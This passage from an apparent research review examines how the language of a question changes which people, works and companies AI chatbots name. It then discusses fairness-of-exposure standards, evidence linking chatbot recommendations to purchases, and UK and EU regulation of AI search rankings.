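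Nobody appears to have varied both a model's country of origin and the language of the question while counting which companies the model recommends. Żatuchin's survey of 66 brands used twelve languages but only models from American companies, so it is unclear whether a Chinese or French model would be just as unlikely to name Lithuania's post office when asked in English.

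## People, institutions and cultural works named in different languages

The language of a question also changes which inventors a model names, sometimes by a wide margin. It seems to matter less for musicians and books. Researchers have hardly tested whether it matters for universities, politicians and charities.

### Inventors with rival claims

Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 such disputes and analysed 75,896 answers. Five of the models were Chinese, five American and one French. For each person, the researchers compared answers in the main language of the country that claims the invention with answers in the other eleven languages.

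| Person | Invention | Language | Named in that language | Named in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui | printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci | telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
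| Wright brothers | airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

The Wright brothers and Newton resemble global brands, which models name in every language, while Popov resembles a local brand. But Popov's gap of 37 points is less than half the 80 points that Żatuchin measured for local brands. The gap is probably smaller partly because these answers were long and usually discussed several candidates, whereas a list of recommended suppliers may hold only four names. Popov is also far better known abroad than a local brand such as Lithuania's post office.

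The questions also reduced the gap because about four in five offered two names, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", and a model usually repeats names that appear in the question. Across 49 people, Guey and colleagues found that asking in the person's associated language multiplied the odds of a mention (p/(1 − p) for a mention rate p) by 1.80, enough to raise a rate of 50% to 64%. For questions that offered no names, it multiplied the odds by 3.01, enough to raise 50% to 75%. The percentages in the table appear to combine both kinds of question, so they probably understate the effect for someone who doesn't already know the candidates.

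Two AI models recorded the names in the answers, and they might have recognised Popov more easily in Russian script than in a transliteration. To check this, the researchers looked only at people from countries that use the Latin alphabet, and the odds still rose by 49%. A Russian or Chinese answer would write Santos-Dumont in another script, so their argument that these names look identical in every language isn't quite right. The two models agreed on 98.4% of their decisions, but they could share a weakness, and no person checked a sample.

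Only 4.6% of answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor and left out the rivals. The figure was higher for insulin, at 23.6%. The best-known candidate there is the Canadian Frederick Banting, and a rival is the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Questions that offered no names produced such answers 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for questions that offered two.

The language effect was larger for people whom their countries honour in ways such as holidays, banknotes and museums. The researchers found no such honours for Choe Yun-ui, but models still named him 11 points more often in Korean, so official commemoration is at most part of the cause.

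### Musicians, books and other works

An earlier experiment with musicians found much smaller differences between languages. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other performers and counted their countries of origin. Kruspe prompted ChatGPT in English, Spanish and Chinese, and the French model Mixtral in English and French, three times each. Western performers, especially Americans, dominated the lists in every language. Spanish questions brought slightly more names from Spain and South America, and Chinese questions slightly more from China, but Kruspe considered the results inconclusive.

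A list of 100 has room for many Chinese singers, so the small effect cannot be due to a lack of places. The request for a "Top 100" may have led the models to draw on international rankings, which are much the same in every language. Both models are also now old.

Comparing cultural works across languages is harder than comparing singers' nationalities, because a novel or a dish may have a different name in each language. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles this with Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database that gives each person, place or work one identifier and lists its names in many languages. Seven models each wrote 500 short texts for every combination of topic, country and language. The texts described everyday scenes, such as a person from a given country having dinner, and the topics were food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport.

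An OpenAI model then picked out the relevant names, and a program looked each one up in Wikidata, first in the language of the text and then in English. Some names have several entries, such as "Lemon", which is both a fruit and a film. The program followed each entry's links to broader categories and kept the entry that led to the right topic, here food. Every version of a name then had the same identifier, so the researchers could compare languages without translating anything. The same step would let a survey of brands count 大众 and Volkswagen as one company.

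For each combination, Zhao and colleagues counted how many different items the 500 texts contained. When they asked in English about books and the United States, one model, which they do not identify, mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. A short scene needs only one title, so a model that strongly favours one book will repeat it, while a request for ten American novels would require other titles. English is the main language of the United States, so using a country's own language doesn't guarantee variety.

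Texts about a country contained an average of 26.5 different items when the prompt was in the country's own language and 23.6 when it was in another, a gain of about 12%. There were many exceptions across models, languages and topics. The choice of model mattered more than the language of the prompt, with averages ranging from 14.6 items for DeepSeek to 36.7 for a version of Llama 3.

The researchers also measured the share of items that came from the country in question. When a prompt named no country, Llama 3 tended to choose items from the country where people speak the prompt's language. Naming the country usually raised its share, and the rise was greatest in English. Zhao and colleagues infer that models respond more strongly to cultural cues in English. However, a Turkish prompt already brings up many Turkish items without naming Türkiye, so the share has more room to rise in English.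 The result still suggests that someone who asks in English can recover some local names by naming the country, which the English questions about accounting software in Tallinn did not do.

Items for the same country differed widely between languages. The average overlap (Jaccard index) ranged from 0.11 for Mistral to 0.21 for the largest Llama model. These figures exaggerate the differences a user would see, because a dish that appears once in 500 texts counts as much as one that appears in nearly all of them. Some names may also be missing from Wikidata in the smaller languages. Another group collected names for the *Camellia* benchmark and found 253 Indian dishes in Wikidata in Hindi but only 24 in Malayalam, another major Indian language.

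### Local names where only local names fit

In that benchmark, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, tested whether models prefer Western names even when a sentence clearly calls for an Asian one. They took sentences from social media in nine Asian languages and removed a name from each, such as the drink that someone must try in Korea. They then filled the gap with 50 names from the local culture and 50 Western ones, and calculated how probable four open models considered each. Their score compares every local name with every Western name:

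score = pairs in which the Western name is more probable / all pairs × 100

The score for these sentences should be close to 0, but in most cases it was between 30 and 40. It was only slightly higher for sentences that any name would fit, so the models made little use of the clues. Alibaba's Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which may be because it was trained on more text in those languages, although its developers have not published how much of each language they used.

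A score of 35 does not mean that users would see a Western name 35% of the time. A model could rank soju first and still assign many obscure Korean drinks a lower probability than lemonade. Users would see soju, but the obscure drinks would raise the score. The calculation also penalizes names with many tokens. The result shows that models have learned the less common local names poorly, but it is weak evidence of which names they would give in an answer.

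Naous and colleagues also asked the models to find a name in a paragraph, a skill that matters when a chatbot reads web pages. Qwen's accuracy differed by 16 percentage points between Korean and Western names in Korean paragraphs, but by under 3 points in English versions of the same paragraphs. In most of the languages, the models found local names more easily than Western ones, although Llama and Qwen did worse with local names in Vietnamese and Urdu.

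The language of a question can also change which country the answer assumes. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without mentioning a country. They gave these requests to five open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, then translated the answers into English. Another model labelled each answer as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish, and most labels matched the original language.

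The labels did not include "none of these", so a single mention of rupees might have been enough to determine the label. Jain and Chopra did not count names either. Still, an answer that assumes the user lives in India may be more likely to name Indian schools or hospitals. However, an AI judge scored every model highest in English and lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and answers first written in Hindi still scored lower after translation into English. A Hindi speaker might therefore get more local names but less useful guidance about them.

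### Athletes and scholars

Most research on named people uses only English, so it can't measure a representation gap. It can still show whether models prefer famous or Western names when the language stays the same.

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) compared six models with 100 online workers in the United States. When asked to name ten famous Olympic swimmers, the workers gave a larger share of Asian swimmers (28%) than any model did. The models also had to give each swimmer's country. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the models' lists leaned even further towards North America.

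American swimmers have won more Olympic medals than swimmers from any other country, so the models' lists could be closer to the sporting record than the people's. The models did not always favour the West. When asked to choose a successful country and write about it, they picked an Asian country at least 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the people. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

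Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They compared the answers with their own lists of 50, compiled from citation counts and expert judgment. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models' answers did not differ significantly from these lists in the shares of men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the comparison lists contained, though chance could explain that.

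This counts against the idea that models always add a Western or male bias of their own. But the comparison lists consisted mostly of men, so the models reproduced the existing imbalance. The test could also miss moderate differences. If half the names on one list of 50 come from developed countries, the share on another would have to reach about 70% for the difference to be significant. The researchers dropped broader subjects, such as AI in healthcare, because most of the papers that models listed there did not exist. This left only fields in which the models were relatively accurate, and the researchers tested those only in English.

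Models may still favour famous scholars within each group. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barolo and colleagues in which models favoured senior, highly cited physicists when asked to name leading ones. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' result, because a model can choose the most cited people from every country.

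### Universities, politicians and charities

Chatbots' university recommendations also concentrate on a few well-known names. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Llama model recommended universities in 48% of the world's countries, while a Gemma model recommended universities in only 17.4%. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which elite universities, which enrol under 9% of students, received 72% of models' suggestions.

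Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache had four models score fictional applicants from 0 to 10, changing only the applicant's name or university. To separate the effect of prestige from that of country, they used a prestigious and a less prestigious university in both the United States and Latin America. A prestigious university raised the score by 0.19 points, and a university in a developed country raised it by 0.13. Whether the applicant's name was English, Latino or Arabic made no significant difference. Both university effects are small, as was a famous skincare brand's advantage over an invented one with better details. As with brands, being left off a list of suggestions is probably a bigger obstacle than a slightly lower score.

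Few audits both vary the language of the question and let the model choose which names to give. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) describes questions in several languages, but each question supplies three universities, such as Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua, for the model to score. It therefore cannot show whether a model asked for suggestions names Kyoto more often when a student asks in Japanese than in English.

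The closest study of politicians, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), has the same limitation. It compares how models treat politicians in several languages, but it supplies their names. The pairs that models treated most similarly often shared a first name, such as Piotr or Jacek, rather than a party. This suggests that a model with little information about a politician relies on the name itself, and such a model would be unlikely to name that person unprompted.

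No audit seems to have examined which charities chatbots name in different languages. The mental-health audit varied the language, but it counted the sites that chatbots cited, not the organisations they recommended. A similar gap is plausible for charities, since one that works in a single country has much in common with a local brand.

### Biographies missing from some Wikipedias

Wikipedia could be one source of these differences. Ki and colleagues point out in *Where's Waldo?* that its language editions are not translations of one another, because different groups of volunteers write them. *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0* (2019, first published in 2010) found that more than 74% of the subjects in 25 editions had an article in only one. *World Literature According to Wikipedia* (2017) suggests that a writer's popularity in an edition depends on the writer's ties to its language. Even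 when several editions cover the same person, the amount of detail can differ substantially, according to *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026).

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed Wikidata entries for 6.5 million people in August 2026. Of these entries, 68% gave the person's name in German, 42% in Chinese, 18% in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. The figure for English was 100%, possibly because of how Kronk collected the data. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the recorded citizenships but have 14% of the world's population. Norway accounted for 3.4%, roughly 50 times its share of the world's population, while Indonesia accounted for 4.1%.

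Suppose an Estonian poet has a long article in the Estonian Wikipedia and none in the Hindi Wikipedia. Developers usually include Wikipedia in a model's training data, often several times over, so the data would repeat the Estonian article and perhaps contain nothing about her in Hindi. If someone then asks in Hindi for important European poets, the model can name her only by using what it learned in another language. Web search may not help, because a search in Hindi would find no Wikipedia article about her. Lists and school materials based on the Hindi Wikipedia would omit her too.

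*ECLeKTic* tests models on facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers. The best models transferred about two-thirds of the facts they knew in the original language to other languages, with GPT-4o at 67% and Gemini 2.0 Pro at 65%. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). Telling the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its rate from 62% to 70%, so the model had some of the missing knowledge but needed a cue to recall it.

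These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also can't isolate the effect of the missing article. Its designers assume that when a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the rest of the web in that language has little about it either. If so, adding an article would fill only a small part of the gap.

Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of a cause. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers trained an English model further on Persian text after removing everything about certain subjects. Any knowledge of those subjects that the model showed in Persian therefore had to come from English. On facts it knew in English, it scored 39.9% in Persian, compared with about 26% expected from a model without that knowledge. After allowing for that baseline, it had carried over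 only about a fifth of the facts. However, removing all Persian text about a person is a much larger change than removing one biography, and the questions tested facts rather than whom the model would name.

Guey and colleagues came closest to linking Wikipedia with the people models name. They tested whether models named inventors more often in the languages of the inventors' own countries because Wikipedia's articles about them were longer in those languages. Adjusting for article length reduced the odds ratio for language only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.50, and length had no clear effect of its own. This is evidence against a simple link between the length of a person's article and whether models name them. But many of these inventors are famous enough to have articles in several languages, so the result provides little evidence about people who have no article.

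Nobody appears to have tested whether adding or removing biographies in one language changes whom a model names. Gaps in Wikipedia may cause models to omit people, or they may simply reflect the same lack of interest that keeps those people out of other text in that language.

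## When a representation gap is unfair, and what it does to market access

If a chatbot names different companies in different languages, it may be matching its answers to what each user needs. It may also be leaving out a suitable supplier because little text about that supplier exists in the language of the question.

### Good service or exclusion

The gap can be defended as good service because the language of a question suggests where the user lives. Someone who asks in Norwegian for accounting software almost certainly files taxes in Norway, so Fiken is a better answer than FreshBooks even if FreshBooks is the better-made product. An English question that names no country could come from anywhere, and Estonian tax software would be useless to nearly everyone who asks it. On this view, there is as little reason for English answers to reflect Estonia's market as for Estonian answers to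 reflect Canada's.

The opposing argument is that a chatbot can exclude a company because little has been written about it, however good its product is. In Chu and Hou's experiment, clearly better details usually outweighed a famous brand, but they can't help a firm that the model never names. Coverage is partly a sign of quality, because reviewers write more about good products. But reviewers also write for large audiences, and few people want to read about Estonian tax software in English.

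Much of the disagreement disappears once the chatbot knows which market the user means. In two of its English answers in Tallinn, ChatGPT advised the user to choose a locally focused system and then named only global products. The good-service argument cannot justify those answers, because the products named did not fit ChatGPT's own advice.

The survey of 66 brands raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its supplier questions used the template "Who are the leading {industry} companies in {market}?", according to *The Language Blind Spot*. If the market in each question was the brand's home country, the English version also named that country, and an answer that omitted the national leader was incomplete. In that case, ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain the large gap for local brands, although missed translations of company names may explain some of it. The survey did not measure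 public opinion of the brands in each country, so it cannot show which language's answers are closer to their real reputations.

### Who may lose

Local firms may lose customers when people in their own market ask chatbots for recommendations in English. These people include foreign residents, visitors and staff at companies that work in English. Foreigners who run Estonian companies through e-Residency need software that handles Estonian rules, and many probably ask in English. But the English answers in Tallinn named no Estonian product.

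Exporters face the reverse problem, as they may be missing from answers in the local language, as FreshBooks was. If a foreign company adapted its software to Norwegian tax rules, Norwegian answers might still omit it, because most Norwegian text about accounting software would discuss its established rivals. An Estonian firm entering Finland could face the same obstacle in Finnish. Answers that serve local-language speakers well today can therefore make it harder for a new foreign competitor to reach those speakers.

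Speakers of minority languages may get a less suitable list than their neighbours do. All six Russian answers that Żatuchin collected in Tallinn mentioned Estonia, but only four named an Estonian product, so having the user's country was evidently not enough to produce a local list every time. In Berlin, Turkish speakers got mostly German accounting products, which is what a freelancer who pays German taxes needs. Mostly German results would serve them badly if they wanted a Turkish-speaking accountant, but Żatuchin did not test such questions.

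New firms may be missing from chatbots' answers in every language, since few pages in any language mention them. Comparing languages would then reveal no gap. *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking* (2022) argues that unfair rankings also hurt consumers, because they drive suppliers out and discourage new ones, which leaves fewer options. This is a prediction about ranking services in general, and there is no direct evidence yet that chatbots have had this effect.

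### Fairness of exposure

Researchers who study search engines and recommendation systems have a more exact way to state these complaints. Exposure is the attention that a ranking brings to an item, and researchers usually estimate it from the item's position, because people look most at the top of a list. Fairness of exposure requires each item's exposure to be proportional to its merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), which credits the idea to Singh and Joachims, expresses it as an equation that must hold for every pair of items:

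exposure of item 1 / merit of item 1 = exposure of item 2 / merit of item 2

An item with twice the merit should therefore get twice the exposure. No single answer can achieve this, because a list of four names gives no exposure to any other supplier. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that researchers instead add up exposure over many lists or calculate its expected value over lists that vary at random. This approach suits chatbots because their lists change from one answer to the next. A supplier's share of all mentions over many answers can serve as a simple measure of its exposure.

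The equation does not define merit. *TFROM* (2021) considers two standards. The uniform standard makes a provider's exposure proportional to the number of items it offers, and the quality-weighted standard makes it proportional to their total quality. People who want answers to mirror a national market use another standard, which measures a supplier's merit by its existing customers.

Suppose four suppliers each sell one accounting program in Estonia: Arvela (the invented Estonian firm, which leads the market), a new Estonian firm, and global brands A and B. An independent test scores their programs 60, 90, 80 and 70 out of 100, in that order. Someone in Tallinn asks a chatbot for accounting software 100 times in English and 100 times in Estonian. Each answer names two suppliers, so there are 200 mentions per language. The table compares each supplier's share of those mentions with its fair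 share under three standards.

| Supplier | Mentions in English | Mentions in Estonian | Fair share by market share | Fair share by quality | Fair share by equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvela | 5% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| New Estonian firm | 0% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| Global brand A | 50% | 30% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Global brand B | 45% | 18% | 18% | 23% | 25% |

The Estonian answers are exactly fair if mentions should match market share, while the English ones give Arvela a tenth of the mentions it should have. If mentions should match quality instead, the Estonian answers give Arvela too many (50% instead of 20%) and the firm with the best program too few (2% instead of 30%). The equal-chance standard leads to nearly the same complaint.

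The total unfairness of a set of answers is the share of mentions that would have to move to another supplier to meet the standard, which equals half the sum of the differences. For the English answers, it is 47% by market share and 45% by both quality and equal chance. For the Estonian answers, it is 0% by market share, 33% by quality and 30% by equal chance. The Estonian answers meet only the market-share standard, which rewards suppliers for the customers they already have. A rule based on market share would protect Arvela from the global brands and preserve its lead over the new firm.

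*FaiRIR* (2022) proposes a compromise that sets aside part of the exposure, β, for equal division and distributes the rest by quality. With n suppliers offering one product each,

fair share = β/n + (1 − β) × share of total quality

*FaiRIR* uses customer ratings to measure quality. If the new firm has no ratings and the formula counts its quality as zero, a purely quality-based standard gives it no share. With β at 0.2 and four suppliers, it gets a 5% share, so some customers can find it.

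*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) also requires that items of comparable relevance get comparable exposure, so that popular items don't become more popular just because people keep seeing them. The drug recommendations from the *Nature Health* study would fail this test badly, because nearly all the first choices went to a single product even though others had the same active ingredient.

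### Which market, and what exposure is worth

The worked example uses Estonia as the market. For a freelancer in Chicago, Arvela's market share is zero and its program is useless, so even 5% of the mentions would be too many. The same English answer can be unfair to Arvela when the user is in Tallinn and too generous to it when the user is in Chicago. An audit has to specify the buyer's market before it compares mentions with market share or quality. It also needs figures for one of these, and Żatuchin collected neither.

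Exposure can also be a poor measure of what a supplier gains. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that exposure is only a proxy for income, so suppliers with equal exposure need not earn the same. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) criticises the usual definitions for assuming that every provider benefits equally from being seen. Arvela would gain less from a thousand mentions in Chicago than from ten in Tallinn. If an audit pooled all languages, Arvela could reach its fair share even if it was named only in Estonian answers to people who already knew it, and English speakers in Tallinn never saw its name.

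*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that exposure proportional to merit can also create envy, meaning that an item would do better with another item's positions. It proposes judging rankings by their impact on each item, such as the resulting clicks or sales. For chatbots, that would require data linking answers to purchases, which outsiders rarely have.

Developers who leave the decision to the model are still choosing a standard. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, data set or CV with only one of two researchers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured researchers from poorer countries, while two small open models favoured those from the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes. The test did not involve companies, but it suggests that models may apply different standards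 when they choose who gets something scarce.

### From an answer to a sale

The market access argument assumes that a chatbot's recommendation leads people to consider a company and then buy from it. How often people ask for recommendations limits the total effect. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use found that product and service recommendations made up about 2% of conversations in 2025.

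The best evidence that recommendations lead people to consider a brand comes from a company that sells services in this field. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel of people in two English-speaking markets who let Scrunch AI, the researchers' employer, record their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand to someone with no recorded interest in it during the previous week, the researchers compared that person's behaviour in the seven days after the answer with the same person's behaviour in earlier weeks.

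| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

People may have wanted the product before they asked. To check this, Iannelli and Ai looked at rival brands that the same answers did not mention. In that comparison, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for the recommended brands and 0.6 points for the rivals. Searches also rose by 3.4 points when the chatbot brought up a brand that the user had not mentioned. Both results make a real effect more likely, but the chatbots did not choose brands at random, and someone could still have had a particular brand in mind. The company also keeps the size of the panel secret.

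Across all mentions, searches rose by about two points whether a brand came first, second or later in the answer, which supports counting mentions rather than ranks. Iannelli and Ai also found no sign that recommendations have a larger effect for less familiar brands. However, they chose widely recognised brands, so the result may not apply to a firm as obscure as Arvela.

Each recommendation has a small effect. Suppose 1,000 freelancers in Tallinn who have never looked up Arvela ask in English, and its recommendation share rises from 0 to 40%. If each of the 400 extra recommendations raised the chance of a visit by 2.4 percentage points, as in the panel, about ten more people would visit Arvela's site within a week. Some of them might buy, but the panel data do not include purchases.

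Experiments show that a chatbot can also change which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so differences between the books cannot explain the results. People who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time. People who used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally chose one 26.8% of the time, which is not significantly higher.

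When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the label, 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they noticed any bias. If people overlook active promotion, they are unlikely to notice when an answer leaves out a company.

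Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead, so keeping it meant giving up a small amount of money. Across the groups, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences. The persuasion thus changed which book people chose without making them value it noticeably less. The 61.2% came from a chatbot told to push a random fifth of all products, which developers do not normally do, so it does not estimate what happens after ordinary advice. The experiment also did not test what happens to products the chatbot never mentions.

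When an AI agent does the buying, its choice determines which company makes the sale. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products in a mock shop, with the products in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose some brands of stapler. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales from some products to others. These models are now old. The shop also supplied every product's name, so the agents didn't have to come up with names themselves, which is the step at which a local firm is most likely to be left out.

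The sales evidence closest to the language question comes from an online shop's search. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large cross-border retailer that translated shoppers' searches into English before matching them with products. In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly gave some people who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish a system that used generative AI to work out what they meant, while the others kept the basic translation. Among 1.85 million shoppers, the new system raised sales by 2.9%.

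The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly 6%. Still, it is randomised evidence that handling a language badly can reduce a shop's sales. It does not show which sellers gained. Across the retailer's AI projects, estimated gains were often larger for small and new sellers, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. Two of the researchers worked as consultants for the retailer during the project, and a third was its employee.

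No published study appears to have measured whether a company loses sales because a chatbot omits it in one language. Żatuchin warns that a company that checks only English answers will not see the rivals "that take its customers", but he counted names in answers and did not measure lost customers. A chatbot's developer could test for lost sales by randomly adding a suitable local supplier to some English answers and comparing that supplier's sales with and without the addition.

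Even if a better list led more people to the right product, they might not keep the whole benefit. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that companies' price changes can offset what consumers gain when AI matches them with better products. For example, Arvela might be able to raise its prices if English answers started to include it. The same paper cites research in which AI-suggested search phrases led people to consider a wider range of products, so AI advice does not always narrow the market.

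### What regulators require

Britain has the most specific rule on ranking in AI answers. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose special rules on it. The CMA says businesses had told it that Google's rankings were neither fair nor transparent. In June 2026 the CMA responded with a fair-ranking requirement, and Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

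The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. Google must not consider whether a website's owner advertises with it, has other contracts with it, or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. It must judge its own products by the same criteria as equivalent products from other companies.

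Neither the notice nor the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* mentions language. The notes give relevance, quality and "user context" as examples of acceptable criteria. The language of a question could well count as user context, in which case Google could rank Polish pages higher for a Polish question without breaking the rule.

The requirement would also do little for a single omitted company. It covers the ranking and presentation of search results, and it is unclear whether a company's name in the AI's own sentences counts as a result. It does not apply to ChatGPT. Google must report complaints to the CMA if at least 50 publishers object to a major ranking change within 30 business days, but complaints only about one publisher's place relative to another's do not count. A group of Welsh-language businesses would therefore have a better chance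 of getting a complaint considered than one business alone.

ChatGPT now falls under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function.

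That function is now subject to risk assessments, risk-reduction measures, independent audits, data access and transparency reports, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers questions partly by searching the web. It is not yet clear how far the duties extend to recommendations that ChatGPT makes from stored knowledge, without a search.

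Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments to take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. However, the risks it lists include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and consumer protection. An assessment might therefore examine whether ChatGPT gives worse consumer advice in Estonian than in English. It is unclear whether leaving Estonian suppliers out of English answers counts as such a risk.

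Other laws deal with different causes of unfair ranking. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, and EU consumer law requires search services to disclose paid placement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, but it could do so more easily over a hidden payment for a recommendation than over an unpaid omission. A company would struggle to use any of these rules if a chatbot left it out because few people had written about it in English.

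Regulators will also need suitable tests to investigate such gaps. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* argues that audits of product recommendations should use the chatbot websites that consumers use, because consumers do not normally ask through an API. Using the website also matters for an audit of language because its answers reflect the user's location.

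## Ways to narrow the gap, and how well they work

AI developers, users and companies can each try to narrow a representation gap. Most tests of the possible remedies measure recalled facts, cited pages or the variety of names. Few check whether a suitable local supplier appears in the answer.

### More training text, and in which language

Developers can train on more text in under-represented languages. Takase and Honda's results suggest that this improves a model's answers about a country when someone asks in that country's language.

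More Estonian text about Arvela, the invented accounting firm, may do much less for English answers than for Estonian ones, because facts transfer only partly between languages. It could widen the gap by raising Arvela's mention rate in Estonian while the English rate stays near zero. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found little transfer from English to Persian, but those languages share no script and almost no vocabulary. A name spelled the same in Estonian and English, such as Arvela, may transfer better. Still, developers who want Arvela to appear in English answers may need English text about it, such as translated Estonian reviews. Translation costs money and can introduce errors. Neither study counted recommended companies, so they don't show how much text it would take to change a recommendation.

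### Routing a question through another language

A cheaper approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told six models without web search to translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. They used *ECLeKTic*, a set of questions about subjects covered in only one language's Wikipedia, and a second set about more widely known facts. The table shows the gain in correct answers, in percentage points, over asking the question directly.

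| Method | Local facts | Widely known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | 6 | 7 |
| Go through English | 9 | 12 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 15 | 16 |
| Do the same 13 times and combine the answers | 21 | 20 |

Reasoning in the original language takes about as much computation as choosing another language, so the switch itself accounts for much of the gain. English was not the best language to switch to, probably because models recall much local knowledge more easily in the local language.

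Repeating the process 13 times multiplies the computation needed, and the model then has to choose among conflicting answers. Counting a question as correct if at least one attempt was right gave a gain of more than 44 points on local facts, about twice the gain from the best method. Diskind and colleagues caution that the 44-point figure is optimistic, because more attempts also produce more lucky guesses.

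Choosing would be even harder for recommendations, which have no single right answer. If Arvela appears only in the Estonian attempt, a majority vote removes it. The model would also have to detect that a question about accounting software depends on the user's country, which is less obvious than where a fact about an Estonian poet comes from.

Names that change between languages need a different remedy. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that models give more consistent facts across languages when they link the different forms of a name, such as 大众 and Volkswagen, to one concept, and that prompts can improve consistency by helping them do so. This approach would help little with Fiken or Arvela, whose names stay the same across languages.

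### A second search, and the user's location

A chatbot can search in both English and the local language, and ChatGPT often seems to do so when the question is not in English. For an English question from Tallinn, it would need to add a search in Estonian.

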